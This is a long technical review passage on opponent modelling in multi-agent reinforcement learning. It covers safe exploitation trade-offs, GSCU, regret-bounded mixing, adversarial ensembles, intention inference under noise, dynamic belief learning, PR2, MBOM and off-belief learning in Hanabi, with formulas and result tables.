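In matching pennies, where the ego agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, the safe strategy is to flip a fair coin. Suppose the opponent always plays heads. An agent that believes this earns $\lambda$ on average, which is $1-\lambda$ less than the 1 it could have earned. An agent that believes the opponent always plays tails earns $-\lambda$, a shortfall of $1+\lambda$. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for any $\lambda$. Even an agent that ignores its belief ($\lambda=0$) has a risk of 1, because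 it earns 0 on average when it could have earned 1.

No strategy avoids this tradeoff. To miss at most $1-\lambda$ when it correctly expects tails, a strategy must play heads with probability at most $(1-\lambda)/2$ whenever it expects tails. If the opponent instead plays heads every time, the strategy earns at most $-\lambda$, so its risk is at least $1+\lambda$.

Li and colleagues extend the result to one-shot games in general, including those that are not zero-sum. Their upper bound on risk is lower when the types resemble one another, because even a wrong belief is then close to the truth. The bounds match exactly if the game is fair (its equilibrium value is zero) and the opponent might use any strategy.

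Games with many steps need a different construction because each action affects later states. The agent estimates each action's value under the policy it expects and under the worst-case policy, weights the two values by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and takes the action with the highest total. Li and colleagues prove that this achieves the best possible trade-off up to constant factors, but those factors are so large that the resulting bounds can be uninformative. For example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two returns can differ by at most 20, but the upper bound on the missed opportunity is about 374 when $\lambda$ is one half and the safe value is 0.

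The trade-off also leaves open how to set $\lambda$. Li and colleagues vary it by hand, for instance in a simulation based on elephant tracking data, where a defender protects a herd from six possible types of poacher. An agent that plays repeatedly could instead use its results to adjust how far it trusts the belief.

### GSCU: letting results decide

Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, do this with a method they call GSCU. It has two steps before play and two during it:

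1. A VAE learns to represent the policies of a set of training opponents as vectors, called policy embeddings.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a single network that takes an embedding as an extra input and learns a best response to the policy it stands for. Earlier methods trained a separate response for each opponent.
3. During play, GSCU keeps an approximate posterior over the embedding of the current opponent and updates it after each episode. It never has to decide which training opponent it is facing. Conditioning the network on the latest estimate gives the greedy policy.
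4. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses between the greedy policy and a fixed conservative one.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. An adversarial one makes no assumption about how payoffs change over time, which suits an opponent that may be learning. Exp3, a standard example, gives the greedy and conservative policies weights $w_g$ and $w_c$, and picks each with a probability proportional to its weight. After earning $r$ with policy $k$, which it had picked with probability $p_k$, it updates that policy's weight:

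$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{w_g + w_c}, \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{r}{p_k}\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by $p_k$ corrects for bias that would otherwise arise because the algorithm gets fewer reward samples from policies it seldom picks.

Fu and colleagues report that using a bandit to choose between the two policies has lower theoretical regret than keeping to either one. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward the best fixed choice would have received in hindsight. An agent that is always greedy may lose a constant amount of reward per episode if its embedding is wrong, and an agent that is always conservative may do so if the embedding is right. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $T$. With a bandit it grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

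Despite the method's name, the bandit learns from payoffs, not from the variance of the posterior. This helps when a belief is confident but wrong, because the variance is small even though the agent is losing. However, the bandit learns slowly. The standard Exp3 regret bound for two options is about $1.7\sqrt{T}$ times the range of payoffs after $T$ rounds. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a player wins or loses at most 2 chips per hand, the bound is about 67 chips over 100 hands, far more than any sensible player would lose.

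Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker and a predator-prey task and found that it outperformed the best earlier methods. Their published code covers opponents seen in training, new opponents and mixtures of the two. It separately covers opponents that adapt during the test.

A later comparison was less favourable to GSCU. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) introduces PACE and uses GSCU as a baseline. PACE gives the agent a bonus during training for behaviour that helps identify its co-player. In Kuhn poker, with ten new opponents and 100 hands against each, GSCU improved as it played but started too far behind to catch up. PACE averaged 0.047 chips a hand, while the best baseline averaged 0.027.

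The low start comes from GSCU's conservative policy, which in Kuhn poker is the equilibrium strategy. None of the test opponents made obvious blunders such as folding the highest card, and against any opponent that avoids these, the first player's equilibrium strategy earns an average of exactly −1/18 chips a hand (about −0.056). It therefore earns no more against the weakest test opponent than against a perfect player, and whenever GSCU plays it, GSCU gives up whatever more it could earn by acting on an accurate belief.

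PACE took the opposite approach. It played aggressively for the first ten hands and reached a showdown in about 64% of them, which let it see the opponent's card more often. This lost some chips early but won more later.

### Raising the stakes only with winnings

GSCU's bandit may lose an amount that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ before it settles on the safer policy. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) show that an agent in a fair zero-sum game can instead limit its expected loss over the whole game to the difference between the best and worst outcomes of a single round, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does. If the opponent keeps to a weak strategy, the agent's winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

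In every round the agent plays a mixture of its equilibrium strategy $\mu^\star$ and a strategy $\hat\mu_t$ that comes from a learning algorithm:

$$\mu_t = \alpha\,\hat\mu_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mu^\star$$

The weight $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\lambda$, but it starts close to zero and doubles only when the estimated payoffs show that another strategy would have beaten the equilibrium strategy by a set margin. The learning algorithm restarts after each doubling.

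The margin keeps the total loss small. In the first phase, $\alpha$ is so low that the agent can fall at most 1 unit behind the equilibrium strategy, and it can leave the phase only once it is at least 1 unit ahead. Both amounts double with each new phase. When the agent enters the third phase, in which it could lose 4 units, it has already gained at least 1 + 2 = 3, so at worst it ends 1 unit behind overall.

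The agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, so it has to estimate what other actions would have earned, and these estimates vary widely for actions it almost never tries. The proof therefore requires an equilibrium strategy that plays every action with probability at least $\delta$. Regret against the best fixed strategy is then on the order of $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, up to logarithmic factors. If the equilibrium strategy never plays some actions, the agent can leave them out too and remain safe, but it can then win only what the remaining actions allow.

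This safety makes the agent very slow to exploit its opponent. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the settings used in the proof start $\alpha$ at about 1/445. Against the opponent that plays rock half the time, the agent would need roughly 7,100 rounds to double $\alpha$ once. It would win fewer than 10 points over the whole game, whereas playing paper throughout would win about 2,500. Müller and colleagues report strong results in experiments with simple sequential games, but for short encounters the theorem guarantees little beyond safety.

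An agent with an explicit model of its opponent can also limit its losses with the search method in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu and colleagues, 2022). The method moves smoothly between equilibrium play and a best response to the model, with a proven limit on how much a perfect opponent could gain when the agent departs from equilibrium. It can keep up with a belief that changes during play because, unlike earlier safe methods, it doesn't have to recompute the strategy for the whole game whenever the model changes.

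### Training against an ensemble of adversaries

Caution can also come from training. Instead of computing an equilibrium, a designer can train the agent against an ensemble of opponents and have it maximise its return against whichever member is hardest for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k}\ J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy of ensemble member $k$. The minimum in this objective ranges over the ensemble, not over every possible opponent. Suppose the ensemble consists of the player who chooses rock half the time and the player who chooses scissors half the time. The best policy for this objective plays rock two thirds of the time and paper one third, and earns about 0.08 a round against each of them, compared with zero for the equilibrium strategy. But it loses 0.67 a round to an opponent that always plays paper.

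If the designer keeps adding the opponent that does best against the current agent, the agent loses its weaknesses one by one and moves towards the equilibrium strategy, but it then also gives up the 0.08. The choice of members in an adversarial ensemble therefore controls the same trade-off between opportunity and risk as $\lambda$ does.

The choice of opponents also determines what a test can show. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, trains against a pool that includes hand-written opponents, one of which never bets. Other hand-written opponents appear only in evaluation. None of the hand-written opponents learns or adapts, so tests against them can show whether the agent profits from unfamiliar mistakes, but not whether an adaptive opponent could lure it into making mistakes.

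### Playing safe with a partner

The assurance that an agent will hardly lose anything depends on the game being zero-sum. Müller and colleagues' regret bound holds in any game and for any safe strategy that uses every action. In a fair zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy never loses on average, so an agent that stays within one unit of its payoff can expect to lose at most one unit. In other games, the safe strategy may do badly, and an agent that stays within one unit of its payoff can do badly too.

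Coordination games have no equivalent of the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who picks one has no protection from a driver who picks the other. The agent could instead assume the worst about its partner. In the stag game this means hunting hare, which guarantees 3 but gives up the chance of 4. If two agents must choose the same one of nine recipes, the best guarantee comes from choosing at random, which succeeds one time in nine. Assuming the worst is also inaccurate when the partner is a teammate, because a teammate is by definition not a saboteur.

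The PACE experiments included a cooperative task of roughly this kind, a partially observable version of Overcooked with nine recipes. The ego agent makes dishes, and its partner handles only the ingredients and dishes it prefers. GSCU's conservative policy here was a generalist that rarely served the partner's preferred dish, so the partner stood still most of the time and GSCU learned little about it. In poker the fallback reduced GSCU's winnings somewhat, but here it also kept GSCU from getting the evidence it needed to stop falling back. PACE succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with around 10% for GSCU and the other baselines.

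Other methods also failed, so the fallback cannot fully explain GSCU's failure. PACE dropped to 17% without its exploration bonus. GSCU also had only five episodes with each partner and updated its greedy policy only between episodes.

Minimising regret is also a doubtful goal when co-players respond to the ego agent. Regret compares the agent's payoff with what another policy would have earned against the same moves by the co-player. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, defection would have earned more against any fixed sequence of moves, so an agent that minimises regret learns to defect. But steady cooperation earns more, because tit-for-tat responds to defection by defecting.

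DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, deal with this by measuring regret against a benchmark that depends on the kind of opponent. They prove that their algorithm's average regret shrinks to zero for each class of opponent they consider, while the regret of an opponent that tries to exploit it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Learning is also harder in principle outside zero-sum games. Ramponi and Restelli (2022), in *Learning in Markov Games*, prove that, unlike in the zero-sum case, the unavoidable regret against a general-sum opponent depends on the number of deterministic policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

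### Mistakes, intentions and retaliation

Defecting is the safe action in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that defects at every alarming sign can start the conflict it was guarding against. Some of these signs are accidents, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Mahadew and Shock (2026) study in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, where each player's chosen action flips with probability $\varepsilon$ before it takes effect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0.

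When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection makes them take turns retaliating until another accident changes the pattern. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages 2.25 instead of 3, however small $\varepsilon$ is, as long as it isn't zero.

The flips are a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and the co-player's intentions and reactions are a source of epistemic uncertainty. An agent that takes every move as intended treats accidents as evidence about the co-player's policy. It lowers its estimate of how cooperative the co-player is, defects more and gives the co-player a real reason to retaliate. An agent that knows $\varepsilon$ can ask what the co-player meant. If it expected cooperation with probability $p$ and then sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives

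$$P(\text{meant to cooperate} \mid \text{defected}) = \frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With 10% noise, an agent that was 95% sure its co-player was cooperative puts a 68% probability on a defection being an accident. If the agent was only 80% sure, that probability is 31%. An accident is the more likely explanation exactly when the agent's prior confidence $p$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate.

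Mahadew and Shock's agent does this calculation while it learns, by counting, how the co-player responds to each combination of intended actions. It selects its own actions by active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that adds an explicit value for information to the value of the expected outcome. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent that takes moves at face value. These are the average scores per round from their search for good settings, with the settings they selected:

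| Noise | Two agents that infer intentions | Two agents that don't | Inferring agent with tit-for-tat | Non-inferring agent with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 10% | 2.76 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 15% | 2.36 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.25 |

When two agents both infer intentions, doing so helps them when noise is low and hurts them when it is 15% or higher. The main experiments, with 30 longer runs per condition, show the same reversal. In those experiments, mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of rounds at 15% noise. Mahadew and Shock also report a consistent advantage with tit-for-tat in those runs, but the scores in the table show little evidence of one.

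Forgiveness was a disadvantage against a win-stay lose-shift co-player, which repeats its action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Always defecting against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, the same average as mutual cooperation. Both agents discovered this, but the forgiving one took longer.

The comparison somewhat favours the agent that infers intentions, since only that agent knows the noise level. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge that giving the simpler agent a prior that reflects the noise recovers much of the advantage. Separating accidents from intentions was also not enough on its own. When the agents did not value information, neither cooperated with tit-for-tat in more than a fifth of rounds at any non-negligible noise level, whereas the full version cooperated in 70% of rounds at 10% noise.

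Mahadew and Shock argue that agents can still recognise accidents when cooperation between two forgiving agents suddenly collapses. At 5%, 10% and 15% noise, an agent that looks at five rounds should attribute up to two defections to chance. The collapse comes from a fall in the probability that the other agent means to cooperate in all five rounds, which is 0.79 at 5% noise, 0.61 at 10% and 0.26 at 15%. Each agent is then often right that the other has turned hostile, and its retaliation makes the other right as well. These probabilities come from the same games that broke down, so they are more useful for describing the collapse than for predicting it.

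Each agent also models the other as following a fixed policy, which is true of tit-for-tat but false when both agents are learning. In that case, their scores depend heavily on how often they update their models. At 5% noise, two agents that infer intentions scored 2.80 a round when they updated every 50 rounds, and 1.83 when they updated every five.

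## Training stability when all the agents are learning

In those games, each agent modelled a learner as though its policy were fixed. Agents that train together from scratch face this problem constantly. By the time an agent has learned from its co-players' behaviour, they have changed their policies. Lin and colleagues call this policy drift. The co-players change partly in response to the agent itself.

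### How a belief goes out of date

Suppose the stag hunter's partner hunted stag in 20 of its first 100 rounds and has since learned to hunt it 90% of the time. If the hunter estimates this frequency from every round so far, it will keep hunting hare for about 370 more rounds, until the average passes 3/4. If it uses only the last 20 rounds, it will switch to stag after about 16. A shorter record lets the hunter adapt faster but is less reliable. Even with a partner that has settled at 90%, the observed frequency is 3/4 or lower about 4% of the time in a 20-round record and about 8% of the time in a five-round record.

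Changes in other agents' behaviour can also disrupt an agent's learning about the environment. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that observes both players' actions needs only nine examples, one for each pair of actions, to learn all the payoffs. *NashDreamer* compared a model of this kind with one that observes only its own player's action. The second model cannot distinguish a change in the opponent's strategy from a change in the rules, and during training its error rose above that of an untrained model.

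A small game shows how the ego agent's own belief sets these changes off. It comes from Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and has these payoffs, the ego agent's first:

| | Co-player plays A | Co-player plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The ego agent gets a higher reward when the two actions differ, and the co-player gets a higher reward when they match. Suppose the ego agent believes that the co-player mostly plays B, and so plays A. The co-player then learns to play A too. Until the ego agent updates its belief, it gets 0 a round instead of the 3 it expected. It then switches to B, the co-player follows, and the cycle starts again. Updating the belief faster speeds up the cycle but doesn't end it. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses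 A half the time.

*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learning agent helps to generate its own training data, so the data may hide differences between co-players that matter later. The paper proves that one model can predict the agent's observations better than another and still lead to worse adaptation once the co-player changes.

### Dynamic belief learning

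Zhai, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Belief for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning*, base the belief on only the last few episodes. Each agent trains on its own observations and the team's reward, without access to its teammates' networks or observations, but it can see what nearby teammates do. At every step, the method works as follows:

1. The agent looks up its 800 most recent steps, each stored with an observation and the teammates' visible actions.
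2. It compares the current observation with the stored ones and keeps the 5% most similar, which is 40 steps.
3. An attention mechanism gives each of these steps a weight $w_i$ for its relevance, and adds the weighted sum of their contents $v_i$ to a representation $f(o_t)$ of the current observation.
4. From the result, $c_t$, a network computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of a Gaussian and draws a sample $\delta_t$.
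5. A decoder predicts the teammates' actions from $\delta_t$. The policy network takes $\delta_t$ alongside the current observation, and so does the value network, which estimates the expected return during training.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$c_t = f(o_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{40} w_i\, v_i$$

The network learns how to read recent behaviour, so when teammates change, the new behaviour in its input can change the belief before any further training. All the parts train together on one loss:

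$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + 0.5\,\big\lVert m_t\,(a_{-i,t} - \hat a_{-i,t})\big\rVert^2 + 0.005\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The PPO loss improves the policy while limiting how much each update changes it. The middle term penalises wrong predictions $\hat a_{-i,t}$ of the teammates' actions $a_{-i,t}$, and $m_t$ excludes teammates that are out of sight. The KL term weakly pulls the belief towards a standard Gaussian.

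Zhai and colleagues tested dynamic belief learning in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO that trains all the agents centrally with information about the full state. Dynamic belief learning matched MAPPO on four of five maps, including corridor, where both won 100% of battles. On the fifth map, 6h vs 8z, where the agents' units are much weaker than the enemy's, it won 48.4% of battles and MAPPO won 88.3%. Zhai and colleagues attribute this gap to MAPPO's access to the full state and to its larger amount of data, since each of their agents learns only from its own experience, about a sixth of what central training uses. Independent PPO, which has the same restrictions but no belief, did far worse than dynamic belief learning.

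Adding a belief does not help by itself. On corridor, a static belief, which predicts teammates' actions without looking at recent history, brought the win rate below that of independent PPO. Adding the Gaussian brought it above, and adding the recent history produced by far the largest gain. The order was the same in Traffic Junction, a simulated crossing where each car has its own reward and an episode succeeds if no cars collide:

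| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| No belief | 73.44% |
| Static belief | 71.87% |
| Belief with a Gaussian latent variable | 75.00% |
| Full method, with recent history | 85.94% |

All four percentages are multiples of 1/64, as they would be if each method had played 64 test episodes. If so, "no belief" differs from each of the next two methods by only one episode. The full method's 12.5-point lead over "no belief" would be eight episodes, or about 1.8 standard errors, before allowing for differences between training runs. So the table is some evidence for using recent history but almost none for the Gaussian.

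Zhai and colleagues believe that the Gaussian helps by representing uncertainty about teammates' policies. But the agent's policy receives only the sample $\delta_t$, which does not indicate how confident the belief is, so the gain does not show that the agent uses its uncertainty. The sampling noise may instead have kept the policy from relying too heavily on predictions that would soon be wrong.

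The policy's reliance on the belief also changed during training. The share of the network's weights applied to the belief fell at first and then rose. Early in training, teammates act almost at random, so even a perfect belief about their policies could predict little about their actions. The belief becomes useful when teammates become predictable, so it helps least while their policies are changing the most.

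### Predicting how co-players will respond

Dynamic belief learning predicts what teammates will do, but not how their behaviour depends on what the ego agent does. Wen and colleagues' method, called PR2 (probabilistic recursive reasoning), models this dependence by splitting the joint policy into two parts:

$$\pi(a_i, a_{-i}\mid s) = \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\;\rho(a_{-i}\mid s, a_i)$$

Here $\rho$ is the ego agent's estimate of how the co-player would respond to action $a_i$. The agent values each of its own actions by averaging over these responses, then shifts its policy towards the actions with the highest values. In a simultaneous game the co-player can't see $a_i$ before acting, so $\rho$ is a guess about how the co-player would adjust.

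Wen and colleagues tested PR2 on the two-action game above. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the ego agent and the co-player choose A. If each player follows the gradient of its own expected reward, $p$ changes in proportion to $1-2q$ and $q$ in proportion to $2p-1$. With very small steps, the pair $(p, q)$ then circles the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) without getting closer. In the experiment, gradient ascent circled the equilibrium, while PR2-Q, a version of PR2 that learns action values, reached it.

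It's doubtful whether reasoning about responses was the cause. PR2 derives $\rho$ from the ego agent's own action values:

$$\rho(a_{-i}\mid s,a_i) \;\propto\; \exp\big(Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big)$$

This formula gives a high probability to whatever response suits the ego agent, which is reasonable for a teammate with the same reward. In the two-action game, however, it predicts that the co-player will respond to A with B 95% of the time, although a co-player that knew the ego agent was playing A would choose A. For small games, Wen and colleagues also describe a version that estimates $\rho$ by counting which actions have occurred together. If both players choose independently, these counts roughly give the co-player's overall action frequencies. The method is then close to fictitious play, whose estimates also settle at one half in this game.

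The convergence proof for PR2 applies when every player uses the method and the game is symmetric with a single equilibrium. That equilibrium must also be either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, a condition on how a player's payoff changes when someone deviates. The proof does not cover the stag game, which has more than one equilibrium. It also does not cover the two-action game, at least in the usual sense of "symmetric", because one player wants to match and the other wants to differ.

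PR2 did best where the players shared a reward. In one such game, the reward has a low peak of 0 near where learning starts and a high peak of 10 across a deep valley. An actor-critic version of PR2 reached the high peak, while almost every run of the other methods stopped at the low one. It also scored highest in a cooperative navigation task. In competitive tasks it beat most rivals but lost to MADDPG, a centrally trained method, and did especially badly when it had to deceive an adversary. Wen and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG's access to PR2's policies during training. The pattern also fits a model that predicts opponents will do what suits the ego agent.

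### Imagining how opponents will improve

A model fitted to past behaviour always lags behind an opponent that is learning. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, try to make up the lag by simulating the opponent's next improvements. Their method, MBOM, has four steps:

1. Before the test, the agent trains with PPO against varied opponents. From the recorded games it learns a model of the environment and a model of how opponents act, called level 0.
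2. During play, it keeps adjusting the level-0 model to the current opponent's actions.
3. It simulates its own response to the level-0 opponent and searches for the opponent actions that would do best against that response. Training on these actions gives a level-1 opponent, and repeating the process gives higher levels.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to weight each level by how well it predicts the opponent's recent actions, and responds to the weighted mixture. Older evidence gradually loses influence.

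Yu and colleagues tested MBOM in two zero-sum games, a simple movement task called Triangle Game and a football task in which the agent is a goalkeeper facing one shooter. Some opponents had fixed policies, some kept learning with PPO, and some also learned to predict the agent's actions and respond to them. These are the average results, with higher numbers better:

| | Fixed opponent | Learning opponent | Learning opponent that predicts the agent |
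|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Game score, MBOM | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 |
| Triangle Game score, level 0 only | −1.14 | −3.23 | −7.10 |
| Triangle Game score, PPO | −13.29 | −18.42 | −20.51 |
| Football win rate, MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Football win rate, level 0 only | 59.4% | 48.8% | 55.7% |
| Football win rate, PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

Imagining improvements made no difference against fixed opponents, because the level-0 model was already accurate enough. It helped only when the opponent was learning, and it helped most when the opponent was also modelling the agent. Because the same agents faced both fixed and learning opponents, this is better evidence than Zhai and colleagues' ablation that the belief has to allow for change.

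Some of the lag remains. When Yu and colleagues gave the policy the opponent's true actions instead of predicted ones, its score in the Triangle Game rose from −1.66 to −0.11 against learning opponents, and from −2.75 to 0.82 against learning opponents that also predicted the agent's actions.

MBOM requires the opponent's rewards to simulate how the opponent will improve. In a zero-sum or fully cooperative game, these can be derived from the agent's own rewards. In a mixed-motive game, the agent must observe them during training, which is often unrealistic. The computation required also grows exponentially with how far ahead the simulation looks, and errors can accumulate from one level of the simulation to the next. MBOM anticipates the opponent's learning but is not designed to influence it.

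### How beliefs create conventions in Hanabi

When the agents are teammates, the loop between belief and policy may stabilise but still cause problems. The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a shared token to give a hint identifying all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card.

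A hint guarantees very little. If a player learns that a card is green, nothing in the rules says whether it is safe to play. But if the partner hints at a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this card". A player's belief about its own hand therefore depends on the policy $\pi$ that it assumes its partner follows. With $\tau^i$ for what player $i$ has seen and $\tau$ for the full history, including hidden cards, the belief is

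$$B_\pi(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi)$$

In self-play, where a team trains only with itself, $\pi$ is the team's current policy. If one player's hints happen to follow a slight pattern, the other player starts to interpret them differently, and the first player then benefits from hinting that way more often. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) uses this loop deliberately in other cooperative games. It alternates between training a belief network on games played by the current policy and training the policy to use the new beliefs. The policy also gets extra reward for actions that make the partner's belief about the acting player's private information more accurate.

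The resulting conventions can be arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how a hint of "blue" may come to mean that the partner should play its leftmost card. Another training run may settle on a different convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained by a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 points with themselves but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Each team could interpret its own hints, but its beliefs were wrong about agents from other runs.

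### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues break the loop by fixing the policy that the belief assumes. An agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ as if all past actions had come from a given policy $\pi_0$ and all future actions will come from $\pi_1$:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) \;\propto\; \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)\,/\,T\big)$$

Here $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$ is the expected return under these two assumptions, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the policy is. If $\pi_0$ acts completely at random, a partner's actions reveal nothing about its private information. The agent can then use only what the rules guarantee, for example that a card hinted to be green is green.

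In a toy game from Hu and colleagues, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess and gain 0.5 points. In self-play, Alice and Bob learn a code in which the light means one of the animals. When an Alice and a Bob from different training runs are paired, they score 10 if their codes agree and −10 if they don't, so they average about zero.

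Under off-belief learning with a random $\pi_0$, Bob infers nothing from the light. Guessing is then worth zero on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5 points. Alice therefore does best by removing the barrier, which brings 10 − 5 = 5 points. Every run converges to this solution, and agents from different runs play well together, but a shared code would have earned 5 points more.

The solution is unique because one can work it out backwards from the last turn. The best action on that turn depends only on a belief that $\pi_0$ determines. The best action on the turn before depends on such a belief and on the last action, which is already known, and so on back to the start. The calculation never uses the agents' behaviour during training. Hanabi is too large to solve backwards, so Hu and colleagues train a network to sample hidden hands consistent with $\pi_0$. They then simulate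 the next few moves from a sampled hand and train the agent on the simulated outcome, while the real game goes on.

Giving an ordinary learner this belief as an extra input would not have the same effect. Hu and colleagues note that such agents would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its meaning. The belief must be used to calculate the expected returns from which the policy learns. This seriously limits belief-conditioned policies in general, since an input constrains the policy only to the extent that training makes the input useful.

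Off-belief learning can also reintroduce conventions step by step. Level 2 assumes that past actions came from the level-1 policy, level 3 assumes level 2, and so on. These are average Hanabi scores from Hu and colleagues, who also compare Other-Play, a method that stops agents from building conventions on interchangeable features such as the names of the colours:

| Method | With itself | With other training runs | With a bot that imitates people |
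|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A later independent measurement supports the claim that level 1 uses almost no conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculates how often each play should fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints, and compares this with the actual failure rate. The released level-1 agents failed only 1.57 percentage points less often than predicted. The difference was 21.68 points at level 5 and 26.16 points in games between people on an online platform.

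The uniqueness result holds only if players take turns. Suppose two players choose simultaneously between two actions and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. There are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either action. Imposing an artificial order on the choices and hiding the first player's choice from the second restores uniqueness, but the resulting policy may depend on the order.

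### Evidence for steadier returns

There is little direct evidence that beliefs about other agents' policies make returns steadier when all the agents are learning. Zhai and colleagues show training curves in which independent learners' win rates fluctuate while those of their own method climb higher. But they don't report the number of training runs or how much the results varied between runs, and a higher win rate does not necessarily mean steadier learning.

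In Coin Game, a grid version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Yu and colleagues had both agents learn at the same time to maximise the sum of their rewards. Over 200 iterations, MBOM's score averaged 8.2 with a standard deviation of 1.2, compared with 7.9 and 2.1 for PPO. These figures cover all of training, so the smaller deviation may mean that MBOM fluctuated less, or only that it learned faster at the start. Petran and Edelkamp found that predictions prevented collapsed runs, but the other forager in their experiment was not learning.

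Shukla and colleagues measure how much an agent loses after a co-player changes its policy, which is close to a measure of steadiness. Their method, ESL (epistemic social learning), gives each agent a belief over a few prototypes, which are learned patterns of behaviour that all the agents share. The belief changes after every observation, while the prototypes change more slowly, each moving towards the behaviour that the agents attributed to it. No prototype's probability can fall below a small minimum, so an agent can return to one that it had almost ruled out.

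In twelve small games, ESL lost less than three rival methods in the roughly 100 rounds after a change. Its total loss, compared with a player that knew the opponent's new policy, averaged 163 points, while the others lost between 187 and 208. The method that lost the most anticipated changes but kept its prototypes fixed, although it best predicted opponents' actions after a change. Freezing ESL's prototypes added 41 points to its loss, and removing the belief from its decisions added 17. ESL's lead was clearest after large changes, but another method lost less after medium-sized ones.

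The opponents in these games switched policies at random times or on a schedule, regardless of what the learner did. The results are therefore evidence about how agents recover when opponents change, but they don't cover cases where an agent's own adaptation causes its opponents to change again.

### Evidence that policies settle

No result yet shows that giving policies a learned belief makes them settle at an equilibrium in games generally. Shukla and colleagues come closest to analysing the full loop, proving that under certain conditions ESL's prototypes approach a set of patterns that are consistent with the behaviour they produce. They note that this set may contain cycles as well as fixed points and need not be a Nash equilibrium. The proof also requires learning steps that shrink over time, but the main experiments used constant steps so that the agents could keep adapting.

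Off-belief learning has a stronger guarantee, but for a narrower class of games. In a turn-based cooperative game, the policy at each level is unique for a given base policy $\pi_0$ and temperature $T$. The policy at a single level need not be an equilibrium, but if repeated levels stop changing, the result is an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than $t_{\max}T/e$ by deviating, where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the game. The guarantee relies on the belief not depending on the team's current behaviour, so it does not extend to methods such as dynamic belief learning, which follow that behaviour as closely as they can.

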